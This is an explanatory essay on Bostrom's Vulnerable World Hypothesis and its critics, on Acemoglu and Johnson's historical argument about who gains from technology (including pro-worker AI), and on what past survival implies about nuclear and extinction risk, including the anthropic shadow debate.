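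Whether a weapon creates a Type 1 vulnerability depends on both its power and its ease of use. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a germ that kills billions from a single release, civilization would probably fall within a few years, since only one team would have to succeed. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if they easily could, whatever the punishment, which would mean more than 8,000 attackers in a world of eight billion people.

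In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, fear is enough to start a war that neither side wants. During the Cold War, missile submarines were so hard to find that neither side could expect to destroy all of the other's weapons in one attack. Bostrom imagines that a new technology makes submarines easy to track and that missile launches are hard to detect. Each government would then have reason to attack before the other did.

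In the warming example, no single person or government can do much damage. Bostrom supposes that the climate is so sensitive to carbon dioxide that temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. He concedes that complex life might never have evolved on such a planet, given how much carbon dioxide the air held in the distant past. A more realistic version uses chlorofluorocarbons, which are strong greenhouse gases and also damage the ozone layer. Industry might have found uses for them on a far larger scale, with severe and delayed effects on the climate. Bostrom guesses that half the world's people would take such a harmful action if it saved each of them less than 1% of their income.

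Bostrom's example of a hidden danger comes from high-energy physics. Experts consider a planet-destroying accident extremely unlikely, but experts can miscalculate. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, scientists predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, assuming that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute. Both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, the Manhattan Project had also calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That calculation was right, and Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo yield estimate instead.

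### Four ways to stabilize the world

Civilization could still avoid disaster if the hypothesis is true, because the disaster depends on both continued technological development and the semi-anarchic condition. Bostrom considers four ways to change one or the other: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals much better, and governing states much better.

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology as unrealistic and argues that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favors selective restriction through differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones. But delay only gives people more time to develop protections, and that time may not be enough if protection is much harder to invent than destruction.

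Changing motives could help when only a few governments have the dangerous technology, but much less when everyone has it. Suppose that devastation might require anywhere from one of the 8,000 potential attackers to all of them, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of potential attackers would then prevent devastation only if it required more than 4,000 of them, which happens in about 8% of cases. Bostrom's own estimate is 5 or 10%.

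Narrower measures also have gaps. Secrecy cannot stop other scientists from making the same discovery. Controls on materials fail if the materials are in every kitchen, and the threat of punishment does not deter people who don't mind being caught. Even if one laboratory is careful, a less careful one may follow.

That leaves policing and global governance. To show what near-perfect policing might require, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI software watches the recordings and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can send the police or a drone. He chose the tag's Orwellian name to remind readers how a government could misuse the system. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP.

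Policing would not prevent a safe first strike, since a government that watches all its citizens can still attack its neighbours. Preventing one would require an institution able to make states disarm or keep their agreements. Some dangers would require both policing and such an institution. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else.

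Bostrom concludes that policing and global governance together would stabilize the world against "most vulnerabilities". The main exception is hidden dangers, which he defines as cases in which even well-coordinated decision-makers would go ahead because they wrongly believe the benefits outweigh the harms. A world government could make that mistake as easily as a laboratory, and nobody outside it would have the power to stop it.

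Bostrom doubts that there would be time to act if states waited for a black ball to appear. Governments failed for decades to get rid of nuclear weapons, although they all accepted that the threat was real. A blogger could explain how to misuse a new laboratory result within a week of its publication, whereas a surveillance system would take years to build. He therefore suggests that states might build the system early and leave it mostly unused.

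Bostrom says the hypothesis gives people one reason to want stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not recommend these measures or judge them overall, because he says almost nothing about their disadvantages.

### Is the world vulnerable?

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen calls the rival view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". On this view, people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if governments become no stronger. He says he implicitly believed this for most of his life, as many technologists still do without having argued for it.

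Both views are hard to test because they concern all possible future technologies, not only foreseeable ones. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Nobody there would have seen a fire, since carbon dioxide smothers most flames. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so the first chemist to make oxygen and a strong spark might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but his example makes it plausible that a civilization could be vulnerable for reasons it doesn't yet understand. It doesn't show how likely that is.

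The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asked for evidence that small groups could do more and more damage with bombs, germs or hacking. Many people in the technology industry were saying so, but he had not seen a data series that showed such a trend. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that one person can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Bostrom's colleague Anders Sandberg, who had found that the lethality of weapons rose enormously up to the hydrogen bomb, but that nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar. The heaviest weapons also need large support teams.

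Kelly's claim is doubtful. In 2015 an airline co-pilot killed 149 other people by flying his plane into a mountain. Few killers in the ancient world could have killed that many without setting fire to a crowded building or a city. Sandberg's comparison is better evidence, although a reader of Hanson's post pointed out that thieves don't pay for the weapons they steal.

Bostrom could reply that his hypothesis doesn't require a trend. In his thought experiment, a chart of the damage individuals could do would have looked just as reassuring in 1932, a year before Szilard's discovery. This is a good reply, but Hanson's evidence still has some value. More than a century of progress in chemistry and biology has given lone attackers many new opportunities. If that progress has barely increased the damage they do, easy mass destruction is probably rarer than the thought experiment suggests. Hanson's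 evidence is about individuals, so it doesn't cover the safe first strike, which depends on governments.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want a global catastrophe and that technological development might not continue. But on Bostrom's account, a few people would be enough if the technology were easy to use, and his hypothesis applies only if development continues.

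### Looking into the urn

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, thinks Bostrom takes the urn too literally. He points out that inventors do not draw at random. Each technology builds on earlier ones, so researchers could map which inventions lead to others, much like the "tech trees" in strategy games. They could then find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. He compares this to how a good mechanic knows which parts of a car depend on which and where faults tend to occur, even though the car looks hopelessly complicated to its owner.

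However, nobody has seen a civilization break down the way the mechanic has seen thousands of cars do. Ćirković accepts that the map would be hard to draw, but he thinks sceptics must show that drawing it is impossible, since experts have often been wrong about what technology could never do.

He presents the idea as an addition to Bostrom's framework, and Bostrom could accept much of it. Bostrom already suggests giving the balls different textures, so that people get some clue to a ball's colour before they draw it. But a good map would also show the apocalyptic residual where to look. Szilard faced the same problem, because he could not warn people about the discovery without spreading it. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can increase risk in this way, and that it reduces risk only if somebody acts on the results. A partial map might still be worth having, especially if it identified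 broad fields to avoid and left out the instructions.

Ćirković also suggests that totalitarianism produces many of the people who want destruction, whose origins Bostrom says little about. Ćirković calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance slowly creates a totalitarian society, which radicalizes more people and so seems to justify more surveillance.

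A novel is weak evidence for this. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and is one of Bostrom's own examples, arose in a democracy. Bostrom also estimates that halving the number of potential attackers would remove only 5 or 10% of the risk, so deradicalizing them would not achieve much. He could use the same arithmetic against Ćirković's vicious circle, because doubling the number of potential attackers would add only a little risk. If oppression is a reason to reject the Panopticon, it is mainly because of what it would do to people who are not potential attackers.

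### Would the remedy be worse?

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2022) argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk. He points out that governments caused most of the events that came nearest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20% of Cambodia's. He admits that a world state would, at least in theory, end wars between countries, but many of the worst massacres and famines took place within a single country.

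Tabarrok expects a world state to do harm even if its leaders want to protect humanity. They must stay in power, so they will suppress dissent and look for scapegoats. They will block harmless inventions that might create rivals, since a stagnant society is easier to control. They will also want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for themselves, so the state would have reasons to seek the black balls it is supposed to keep in the urn.

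His best argument is that having the power to solve a problem does not make a government solve it. Bostrom writes that effective global governance makes the answer to a safe first strike "trivial", because the world authority can forbid it. But governments can already stop subsidizing fossil fuels within their own borders, and many continue because the subsidies benefit well-organized groups. A world government would face similar pressure from lobbies, and it would have no competitors.

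A tyranny can also last longer if it has no competitors. Econlib (2005) argues that totalitarian regimes survive only if they find loyal successors. While freer countries exist, a regime must expose its future leaders to outside ideas, which may weaken their faith in the system, or fall behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would not have this problem. In his later post *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries that a world government might decay, destroy civilization deliberately or forbid people to settle other planets. He doubts that present forms of government could run the whole world for long, but fears that a more competent form could do so with the wrong goals.

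Bostrom accepts many of these dangers. He writes that a world government could become a "single point of failure", and that if a bad ideology captured it, political progress might end for good. He has three possible replies to Tabarrok:

- He asks only for narrow powers. States would need to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, and the global authority would need to handle only the most dangerous disputes between countries.
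- Designers could divide control, so that no one could use the surveillance system without the consent of several independent groups.
- Frightened governments may build something worse after the first attack. A system designed carefully in calmer times could prevent that, and so reduce the risk of tyranny.

Nielsen develops the idea of divided control. He finds Bostrom's proposal extreme, but asks whether engineers could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic threats and leave other freedoms alone. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have done with far more information than the East German secret police had. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, so he sees much room for improvement. But those organizations operate in countries with courts, elections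 and a free press, so their record is weak evidence of how a system would perform if it had to work everywhere, including in countries with none of these.

Bostrom's low threshold for devastation also weakens the case for his remedies. A permanent world tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, while a disaster that killed 15% of humanity would leave most people alive to rebuild. Suppose such a tyranny would be 100 times as bad as the disaster. Then even if the disaster were certain, and a world surveillance state were certain to prevent it, the state would be worth having only if it carried less than a 1% risk of permanent tyranny. The case for Bostrom's remedies is much better if the black ball could kill everyone, but that is a stronger hypothesis than the one he defends.

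Bostrom would start with measures far milder than the Panopticon. He suggests background checks for staff in some biology laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that customers would not need their own machines. He warns that such measures cover only some of the dangers and may not work for long. Tabarrok also thinks moderate controls on the most dangerous technologies are much more promising than a world state, but he doubts that governments would choose the right targets. Bostrom thinks scientists should not work on laser enrichment, a potentially cheaper way to make fuel for reactors or material for bombs. Tabarrok replies that a ban would stop companies such as GE and Hitachi, which want it for power stations, but would do much less to stop North Korea.

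## The view that institutions decide who gains and who is harmed

Bostrom and his critics argue mostly about disasters, while the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson worry about technologies that work as their owners intend. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue that the same technology can enrich most people or only a small elite, depending on who decides how to develop and use it. They conclude that gains spread only when workers and citizens have enough power to claim a share.

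Acemoglu and Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson, accept that people now live far better than in 1700. They reject what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that higher productivity automatically raises wages.

### How a machine can lower wages

Average productivity is total output divided by the number of workers, while marginal productivity is the extra output from hiring one more. Employers care about marginal productivity when they decide whom to hire and what to pay. A nearly automatic factory has very high average productivity, but another worker there would add almost nothing.

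Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, explain that automation, in which machines take over tasks from people, can push the two measures apart. A simple identity shows how this affects pay:

average wage = labor's share of output × output per worker

Suppose output per worker is 100 and workers receive 60% of it, so the average wage is 60. Automation then raises output per worker to 110 but cuts labor's share to 50%. The average wage falls to 55, although the economy is richer. Output per worker would have had to reach 120 to keep the wage at 60.

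Automation can still help workers by lowering costs. The industry may then sell much more and hire people for the remaining tasks, or customers may spend their savings on other things that people make. Technologies that create new tasks help workers more reliably because they increase what an extra worker can contribute. The railways, for example, needed drivers, signalmen and repair crews.

Even then, workers who cannot bargain, vote or leave may get little. Some technologies also weaken their position directly, for instance by making it cheaper for employers to monitor them. Acemoglu and Johnson think inventors and employers can choose between technologies that weaken workers and ones that do not, and that profits and political power influence what they choose.

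### Medieval mills and the cotton gin

England had about 6,000 water mills in 1086, and the number roughly doubled over the next two centuries. Mills saved people hours of grinding grain by hand. But many lords could force their tenants to use the lord's mill and pay in grain. In 1191 a churchman named Herbert built a windmill near Bury St Edmunds and argued that the wind should be free to everyone. The local abbot, who owned the competing mills, threatened to destroy it, and Herbert took it down. In the 1330s an abbot of St Albans confiscated his tenants' hand mills and used the stones to pave his parlour.

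These stories show that lords took part of the gain, but not that peasants would otherwise have become much richer. England's population more than doubled in the same period, and in a Malthusian economy that alone would have kept living standards low. The Black Death of 1348–50 supports both explanations. It killed a third or more of the population, and English wages rose even though Parliament tried to cap them. In much of eastern Europe, landowners later responded to a shortage of workers by binding peasants to the land.

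The cotton gin supports Acemoglu and Johnson's view much better. Eli Whitney's 1793 machine separated cotton fibres from seeds, and it raised the amount one worker could clean in a day from one pound to about 50. The American crop grew from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860, and owners and traders moved about a million of them to the new cotton lands of the Deep South.

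The cotton gin automated the cleaning of cotton, which made field work more valuable. In a free labor market, field workers' pay would probably have risen. Enslaved workers could not bargain or leave, so their owners took the gain, and the price of an enslaved person rose instead. Slavery already existed, and the gin made it far more profitable where the law allowed it. Several northern states were abolishing slavery at about the same time.

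### The cotton weavers

In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut this to 300 hours. People who had spun at home lost that work, but cheap yarn created a huge demand for weavers, who still used handlooms. Their weekly wage rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805. Workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779 but soon stopped, because those the machines had displaced could find jobs in weaving.

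Acemoglu and Johnson find that the weavers' real earnings then fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820, and by 1830 their weekly wage was back to 75 pence. Cotton factory workers did not gain either. Their money wage rose from 121 to 124 pence over the same period, less than the rise in prices.

Weavers had little power to resist. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote, the law banned unions until 1824, and Parliament refused the weavers a minimum wage in 1808. In 1819 troops violently broke up a rally for political reform in Manchester, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. That year the economist David Ricardo told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor, but he publicly changed his mind two years later.

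Handloom weavers had lost more than half their real earnings by 1820, but the power loom can explain only part of that collapse. Britain had about 14,000 power looms and 240,000 handloom weavers that year. The first power looms were hardly faster than handlooms, and they gained a large advantage only in the 1820s. Weaving was also easy to learn, and tens of thousands more people took it up between 1806 and 1820 even as pay fell. The case that power looms lowered weavers' earnings is stronger for the following decade, when the number of looms grew to around 100,000.

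### Engels' pause

In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) argued that British workers in general, not just the weavers, gained little from economic growth at first. He found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845.

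Nobody at the time measured national output, so Allen combined later reconstructions. He took output from an index by Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley and divided it by the number of people at work. He took wages from Charles Feinstein's estimates of manual workers' earnings, adjusted for the cost of living. He calculated profits as what remained of national output after wages and rents. By this method, profits rose from about 20% of national output in the late eighteenth century to more than 40% in the middle of the nineteenth.

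Crafts himself later challenged the result in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), where he recalculated the growth in output per worker by Allen's method and got 39% instead of 46%. Estimates of wage growth differ far more. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal Wages?*, used the pay of workers hired by the year, because historians who start from daily wages must guess how many days people worked. Gregory Clark used a different price index.

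| Source of the estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein's index | 12% |
| Feinstein's money wages with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Clark's figure shows no pause over the period as a whole. Allen rejects Clark's price index, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the two higher estimates. Some of the rise in yearly incomes may also have come from people working more days rather than from higher daily pay.

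Crafts's more important objection concerns which prices to use. Historians should compare wages with the prices of what workers buy, such as food and rent, to judge living standards, but with the prices of what workers produce to find labor's share of output. These prices diverged because Britain exported cotton cloth, which was rapidly getting cheaper. Using the prices of what workers produced, Crafts finds that labor's share rose from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen estimated that it fell to 44%. Profits still grew as a share of output, but mainly at the expense of landowners.

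This correction reduces the pause in living standards but does not eliminate it. On Crafts's figures, output per worker rose by 44% between 1770 and 1840, while the purchasing power of wages rose by 27%. But he attributes the slow growth in wages mostly to slow growth in productivity, to which steam power contributed almost nothing before 1830. If he is right, the period is a poor example of technology making a country rich while its workers stay poor.

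Wage figures also leave out living and working conditions. Part of Manchester had 33 privies for 7,095 people, and many workers who had once set their own hours now worked under factory discipline. Acemoglu and Johnson cite the historian Eric Hobsbawm's view that tens of thousands of weavers accepted starvation wages at home because they found factory life intolerable.

### The optimists' reply

Optimists can point out that workers eventually caught up. Allen's own figures imply that between 1780 and 1900 output per worker rose by about 177% and real wages by about 150%. Even the slow early wage growth looks better when compared with the earlier economy. Britain's population grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, more than twice the rate the old economy could have supported without wages falling. Crafts estimates that population growth this fast would earlier have cut real wages by about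 25%, so a small rise was "really quite a good outcome".

This reply is right about the long run, but the eventual recovery in wages did not help a weaver who was 30 in 1806 and died before it happened.

The optimists' other main evidence is the 2% estimate that Andreessen cites, which Nordhaus published in 2004. Nordhaus studied American business from 1948 to 2001 and compared gains in productivity with profits above the normal return on capital. He estimated that innovators initially capture about 7% of the gain, and that competition then erodes their extra profit by about 20% a year. So if an invention saves a million dollars a year, its maker keeps roughly $70,000 in the first year and $56,000 in the second. Almost all the rest goes to other people, mostly through lower prices.

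Acemoglu and Johnson could accept all this, because they are more concerned with how everyone else divides the remaining 98%. Whitney made little from the cotton gin because planters copied it, and Samuel Crompton, who invented an important spinning machine, died poor. Both cases fit Nordhaus's finding. But planters took much of the gain from the gin, and the people who picked the cotton got none. Nordhaus also studied a country with competition law, unions and nearly universal suffrage by the end of the period he covered, so his figure may partly reflect the institutions that Acemoglu and Johnson think necessary.

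### Did reform or growth spread the gains?

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that British workers did better after about 1850 because new industries created new tasks and because workers gained votes and stronger unions. Allen can explain the change without any reform. In his model, new technology raised the demand for factories, houses and other capital. Machines and workers could not easily replace each other, so capital was scarce and profits rose. Workers saved almost nothing, so investment had to come from property owners. Investment grew as profits did, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to rise with output.

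Allen fitted his model to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, but not to the years in between, yet it put the turning point at about the right time. When he removed population growth from the model, the pause disappeared. His model is therefore a serious alternative to the political explanation, although there would be much less to explain if Crafts is right about labor's share.

The timing also favors growth as the explanation for rising wages. Real wages began to rise in the 1830s and 1840s, but the Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote mainly to middle-class men. Many urban workers had to wait until 1867, and unions gained secure legal status only in 1871. These later reforms came too late to start the rise. They may have strengthened it, since wages grew faster than output per worker between 1860 and 1900, but cheap American grain also helped.

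Allen goes further and says that wages could not have kept pace with productivity earlier, because the economy needed the owners' savings. But he estimates that capitalists saved only about a fifth of their profits. In principle, they could have paid higher wages and still invested the same amount by spending less on themselves.

Growth was probably the main reason British wages rose, but the case for crediting reform is stronger for gains that do not show up in wages. Manchester was rich and filthy in the 1840s. Laws, not market wages, kept young children out of the mills, and the historian Simon Szreter has argued that cities paid for clean water and sewers on a large scale only after more working men could vote. The end of slavery in the American South is an even clearer example. Growth would not have ended it, since the cotton economy was booming in 1860. Enslaved people gained their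 freedom through war and a constitutional amendment.

### Pro-worker AI

Acemoglu and Johnson now apply this argument to AI. In an article published in 2025, Acemoglu predicted that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. He based this estimate on the tasks that models from about 2023 could do, so it is a poor guide to the effects of current models. The worry about who gains does not depend on the estimate, and it becomes more serious if AI can do more of the work.

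With the labor economist David Autor, they have since proposed a direction for the technology. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. They distinguish five kinds of technological change:

- Labor-augmenting technology makes workers more productive at their existing tasks.
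- Capital-augmenting technology makes existing machines more productive.
- Automation gives workers' tasks to machines.
- Expertise-leveling technology lets less skilled people do work that once required an expert.
- New task-creating technology produces work that requires new human expertise.

Only the last is unambiguously pro-worker. Expertise-leveling tools, for instance, can help a novice while making an expert's skill less scarce. MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained* gives the example of a data center technician who takes on harder work because AI flags hazards and suggests what to do next.

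Acemoglu and colleagues think the market will produce too little AI of this kind, partly because of a "pervasive pro-automation ideology". Their nine policy directions include tax reform, antitrust enforcement and property rights for workers' expertise. Acemoglu also called for independent AI institutions and a legal framework for data markets in a *Nature* article, which Ekonomim's *Daron Acemoğlu, Nature'a yazdı* summarizes. He warned that both democracy and shared prosperity were at stake.

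Other economists are unconvinced. Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, complains that he still does not know what the term means after reading the paper. Noah Smith, who objects to the idea of "steering" technology, in 2026 reposted Noahpinion's *Book Review* (2024), a long and hostile review of *Power and Progress*.

The history of cotton supports the doubts about steering. Machines automated spinning, yet they brought weavers the best pay they ever had. A government that wanted to protect workers in 1779 could easily have banned the wrong machine. Stronger bargaining rights do not require a government to predict a technology's effects, because workers can use them whatever those effects are. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early industrial revolution teach us about technology and work* argues that workers will need this power even if AI does create new tasks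 for them.

### Unequal gains and sudden catastrophe

The harms in these cases differ from those Bostrom fears because they came from ordinary, profitable use of a technology and built up over decades. The victims also knew who was harming them, and, as with ammonia, there were still people who could change the rules.

Acemoglu thinks the slower danger deserves more attention. ETV Bharat's *AI Discussion Should Focus On 'Pro-worker' Systems To Avoid Widening Inequality* (2026) reports that he urged people to focus on practical policy instead of speculative fears about artificial general intelligence. In a debate collected in Gans (2026), *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, he argued that AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. He asks "Which humans? Whose objectives?" when people say that AI models are misaligned with human objectives.

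Both concerns are about a few people imposing harm on others who never agreed to it. Unequal power could also become permanent. British workers could strike because factory owners needed them, but Ricardo wrote in 1821 that there would be no demand for labor if machines could do all the work that workers do. Strikes would then put no pressure on owners, and an elite that also controlled the police and the army might never have to give up power, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

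But the remedies can conflict. Bostrom's freedom tags might catch someone building a weapon, but they would also let a government or an employer identify anyone trying to organize a union.

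## What past survival shows about future risk

Optimists expect the next powerful technology to turn out well because most earlier ones did, while Bostrom thinks people have simply been lucky. How strongly the same history supports either view depends on how many chances a disaster has had to happen and on whether the next technology resembles earlier ones.

### Why averages hide rare disasters

Past results are a good guide to harms that are common and small. Insurers can price car insurance because crashes happen every day and each one adds to the data. A disaster that nobody recovers from can happen only once, so the data collected beforehand never include one.

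Suppose that each of 1,000 inventions brought a gain of 1 unit and had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster with a loss of 100,000 units. There is about a 37% chance that none of the disasters would happen. In that case, historians would calculate an average gain of 1 unit per invention, although the expected result of each was a loss of 99 units. They would get the same average if the inventions had carried no risk at all.

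The fall in child mortality is strong evidence about what new technologies usually do, but very weak evidence about the chance that one causes a catastrophe. To estimate that chance, people need to know how many times a catastrophe could have happened and didn't.

### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Suppose that the chance of such use is the same every year, and call it *p*. The chance of 81 years without it is then (1 − *p*)⁸¹. By a common statistical convention, researchers reject any value of *p* that would have made so long a peace less than 5% likely:

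(1 − *p*)⁸¹ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 3.6%

At 95% confidence, the long peace therefore rules out only an annual risk of nuclear war above about 3.6%. At that risk, the chance of nuclear war within the next century would be about 97%.

This doesn't mean that the risk is so high, since much lower risks fit the record better:

| Constant annual risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Chance of nuclear war in the next century |
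|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |
| 10% | 0.02% | Over 99.9% |

The record of survival practically rules out an annual risk of 10%, but it is only about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%. Someone who already had good reason to believe the risk was 1% could reasonably continue to. Yet over a century, a constant annual risk of 1% gives about a 63% chance of war, compared with about 10% at an annual risk of 0.1%.

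The 95% also doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true risk is below 3.6%. Calculating that kind of probability requires a starting view about which risks are plausible. Someone who starts by treating every annual risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely should, after 81 years without nuclear war, put the probability of one in the next century at 55%. That starting view is very pessimistic, since it implies a 50% chance of war in the first year, and a more optimistic one gives a lower answer. With only 81 years of data, the answer still depends heavily on the starting view.

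The risk has not been constant either. Only one country had nuclear weapons until 1949, and war was surely more likely during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 than in a quiet year. The bound therefore applies roughly to the average risk since 1945. The average over the next century could be higher or lower, depending on how many countries have the weapons and how they behave.

### Two million years without extinction

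The same reasoning is far more reassuring when the record is longer. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) applied it to extinction from natural causes, including asteroids, supervolcanoes and dangers nobody has identified yet. If the annual extinction rate is a constant μ, the chance of surviving for *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). The paper looked for the rates at which humanity's survival would have been less than a tenth as likely as with almost no risk.

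*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, which by this standard puts the annual risk below one in 87,000. The genus *Homo* is about 2 million years old, which puts the risk below one in 870,000. At that rate, natural causes would have about a one-in-8,700 chance of wiping out humanity in a century. This standard is slightly looser than 95% confidence, which would give one in 670,000 for the genus, but the bound is much lower than the nuclear one mainly because 2 million years is so much longer than 81.

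The genus figure is more debatable than the species figure because it treats the whole genus as a single survivor, although *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* both died out. One estimate for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, is higher than the genus bound but well below the species bound, which is based on 200,000 years of survival.

By one recent estimate, a supervolcanic eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happens about every 17,000 years. This rate is consistent with both bounds because most of these eruptions evidently don't threaten the species. The Toba eruption in Indonesia 74,000 years ago was the most severe of the past 2 million years, and people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

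Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that their bounds cover only risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history, which excludes nuclear weapons because they are too new. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, Kennedy's lower figure would imply an extinction risk of about one in 3,000 in 1962 alone, more than 250 times the genus bound. Modern conditions can also make a natural danger worse, as when air travel spreads a new disease.

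In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues that even humanity's record of surviving natural risks is unimpressive, since horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. The comparison is unfair because it compares one species with a whole lineage. Klotz's better point is that humans, unlike horseshoe crabs, create new threats to themselves through their intelligence.

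### The anthropic shadow

Some researchers think people should trust records of survival even less than this, because nobody would be left to observe human extinction. Survivors will always see a record of survival, however small their chances were.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that estimates based on history understate the risk of disasters that can kill everyone, because only survivors can make those estimates. Their example is a volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and leaves survivors only 10% of the time. If 1,000 planets faced this risk, the eruption would happen on 500 of them, and people would survive on 50 of those. Of the 550 planets that still had people, only 50, or one in 11, would have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took one in 11 as the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

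In general, if the eruption has probability *P* and people survive it with probability *Q*, the factor is (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*, which grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have "no confidence" in historical estimates of events that would certainly kill everyone.

Ćirković and colleagues applied this to a 1983 argument by Piet Hut and Martin Rees that particle colliders would not destroy the Earth by making empty space collapse into a different state. Hut and Rees pointed out that cosmic rays have been producing more energetic collisions for 4.5 billion years, and the Earth and Moon are still here. Ćirković and colleagues objected that if such a collapse had happened, nobody would exist to notice. Max Tegmark and Bostrom had already found a way to avoid this problem. If space often collapsed, most observers would live on planets that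 formed early, whereas the Earth formed fairly late. From this they calculated that such collapses happen less than once in a billion years in a volume the size of our galaxy.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked how much this bias could distort their own bounds. They supposed that early humans had to take a further step, such as developing language or science, before anyone could study the past. If that step could happen by chance at any time, the true bound is at most about twice as high. In a very dangerous world, the few species that survived to develop science would be those that did so quickly, so they would look back on a much shorter history than humans do. The bias becomes severe only if the step always takes a long and nearly fixed time. The researchers find this implausible, partly because some African communities made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such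 behavior became widespread elsewhere.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and argues that no correction is necessary. Long survival is much more likely in a safe world than in a dangerous one, so it is evidence that deadly events are rare. On this view, Ćirković and colleagues left out this evidence, which exactly cancels the bias they found.

A larger set of planets shows how the two effects cancel. A million planets have a one in two chance of an eruption per period, and another million have a one in 11 chance. As before, people survive an eruption 10% of the time. After 11 periods, about 540 of the more dangerous planets will have inhabitants who find exactly one past eruption, compared with about 38,600 of the safer ones. People who find one eruption should therefore think they are about 72 times as likely to live on a safer planet, where the true risk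 matches the frequency they observe, as on a more dangerous one. Deadlier eruptions would not change these odds, because they would reduce both groups in the same proportion.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches the Earth and would have survived whatever happened there. She can infer from the Earth's long history that fatal eruptions are rare, and nobody would accuse her of selection bias. People on Earth know the same facts about eruptions, so they should reach the same conclusion.

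Toby Crisford had argued similarly in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post that he labelled "extremely uncertain". Rose's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), which shared Thomas's paper on the same forum, drew several attempts to defend the effect. One reader described a game in which players are eliminated if they draw a red ball, and argued that the remaining players would wrongly think red balls were rare. He then simulated the game, found that ordinary reasoning gave the best strategy, and withdrew the objection. Another reader, Lukas Finnveden, found a small effect in a universe with several inhabited planets, but only under one disputed theory of how observers should reason about their place in the world. In his example, the probability of the more dangerous hypothesis was 38.5% instead of 35.7%.

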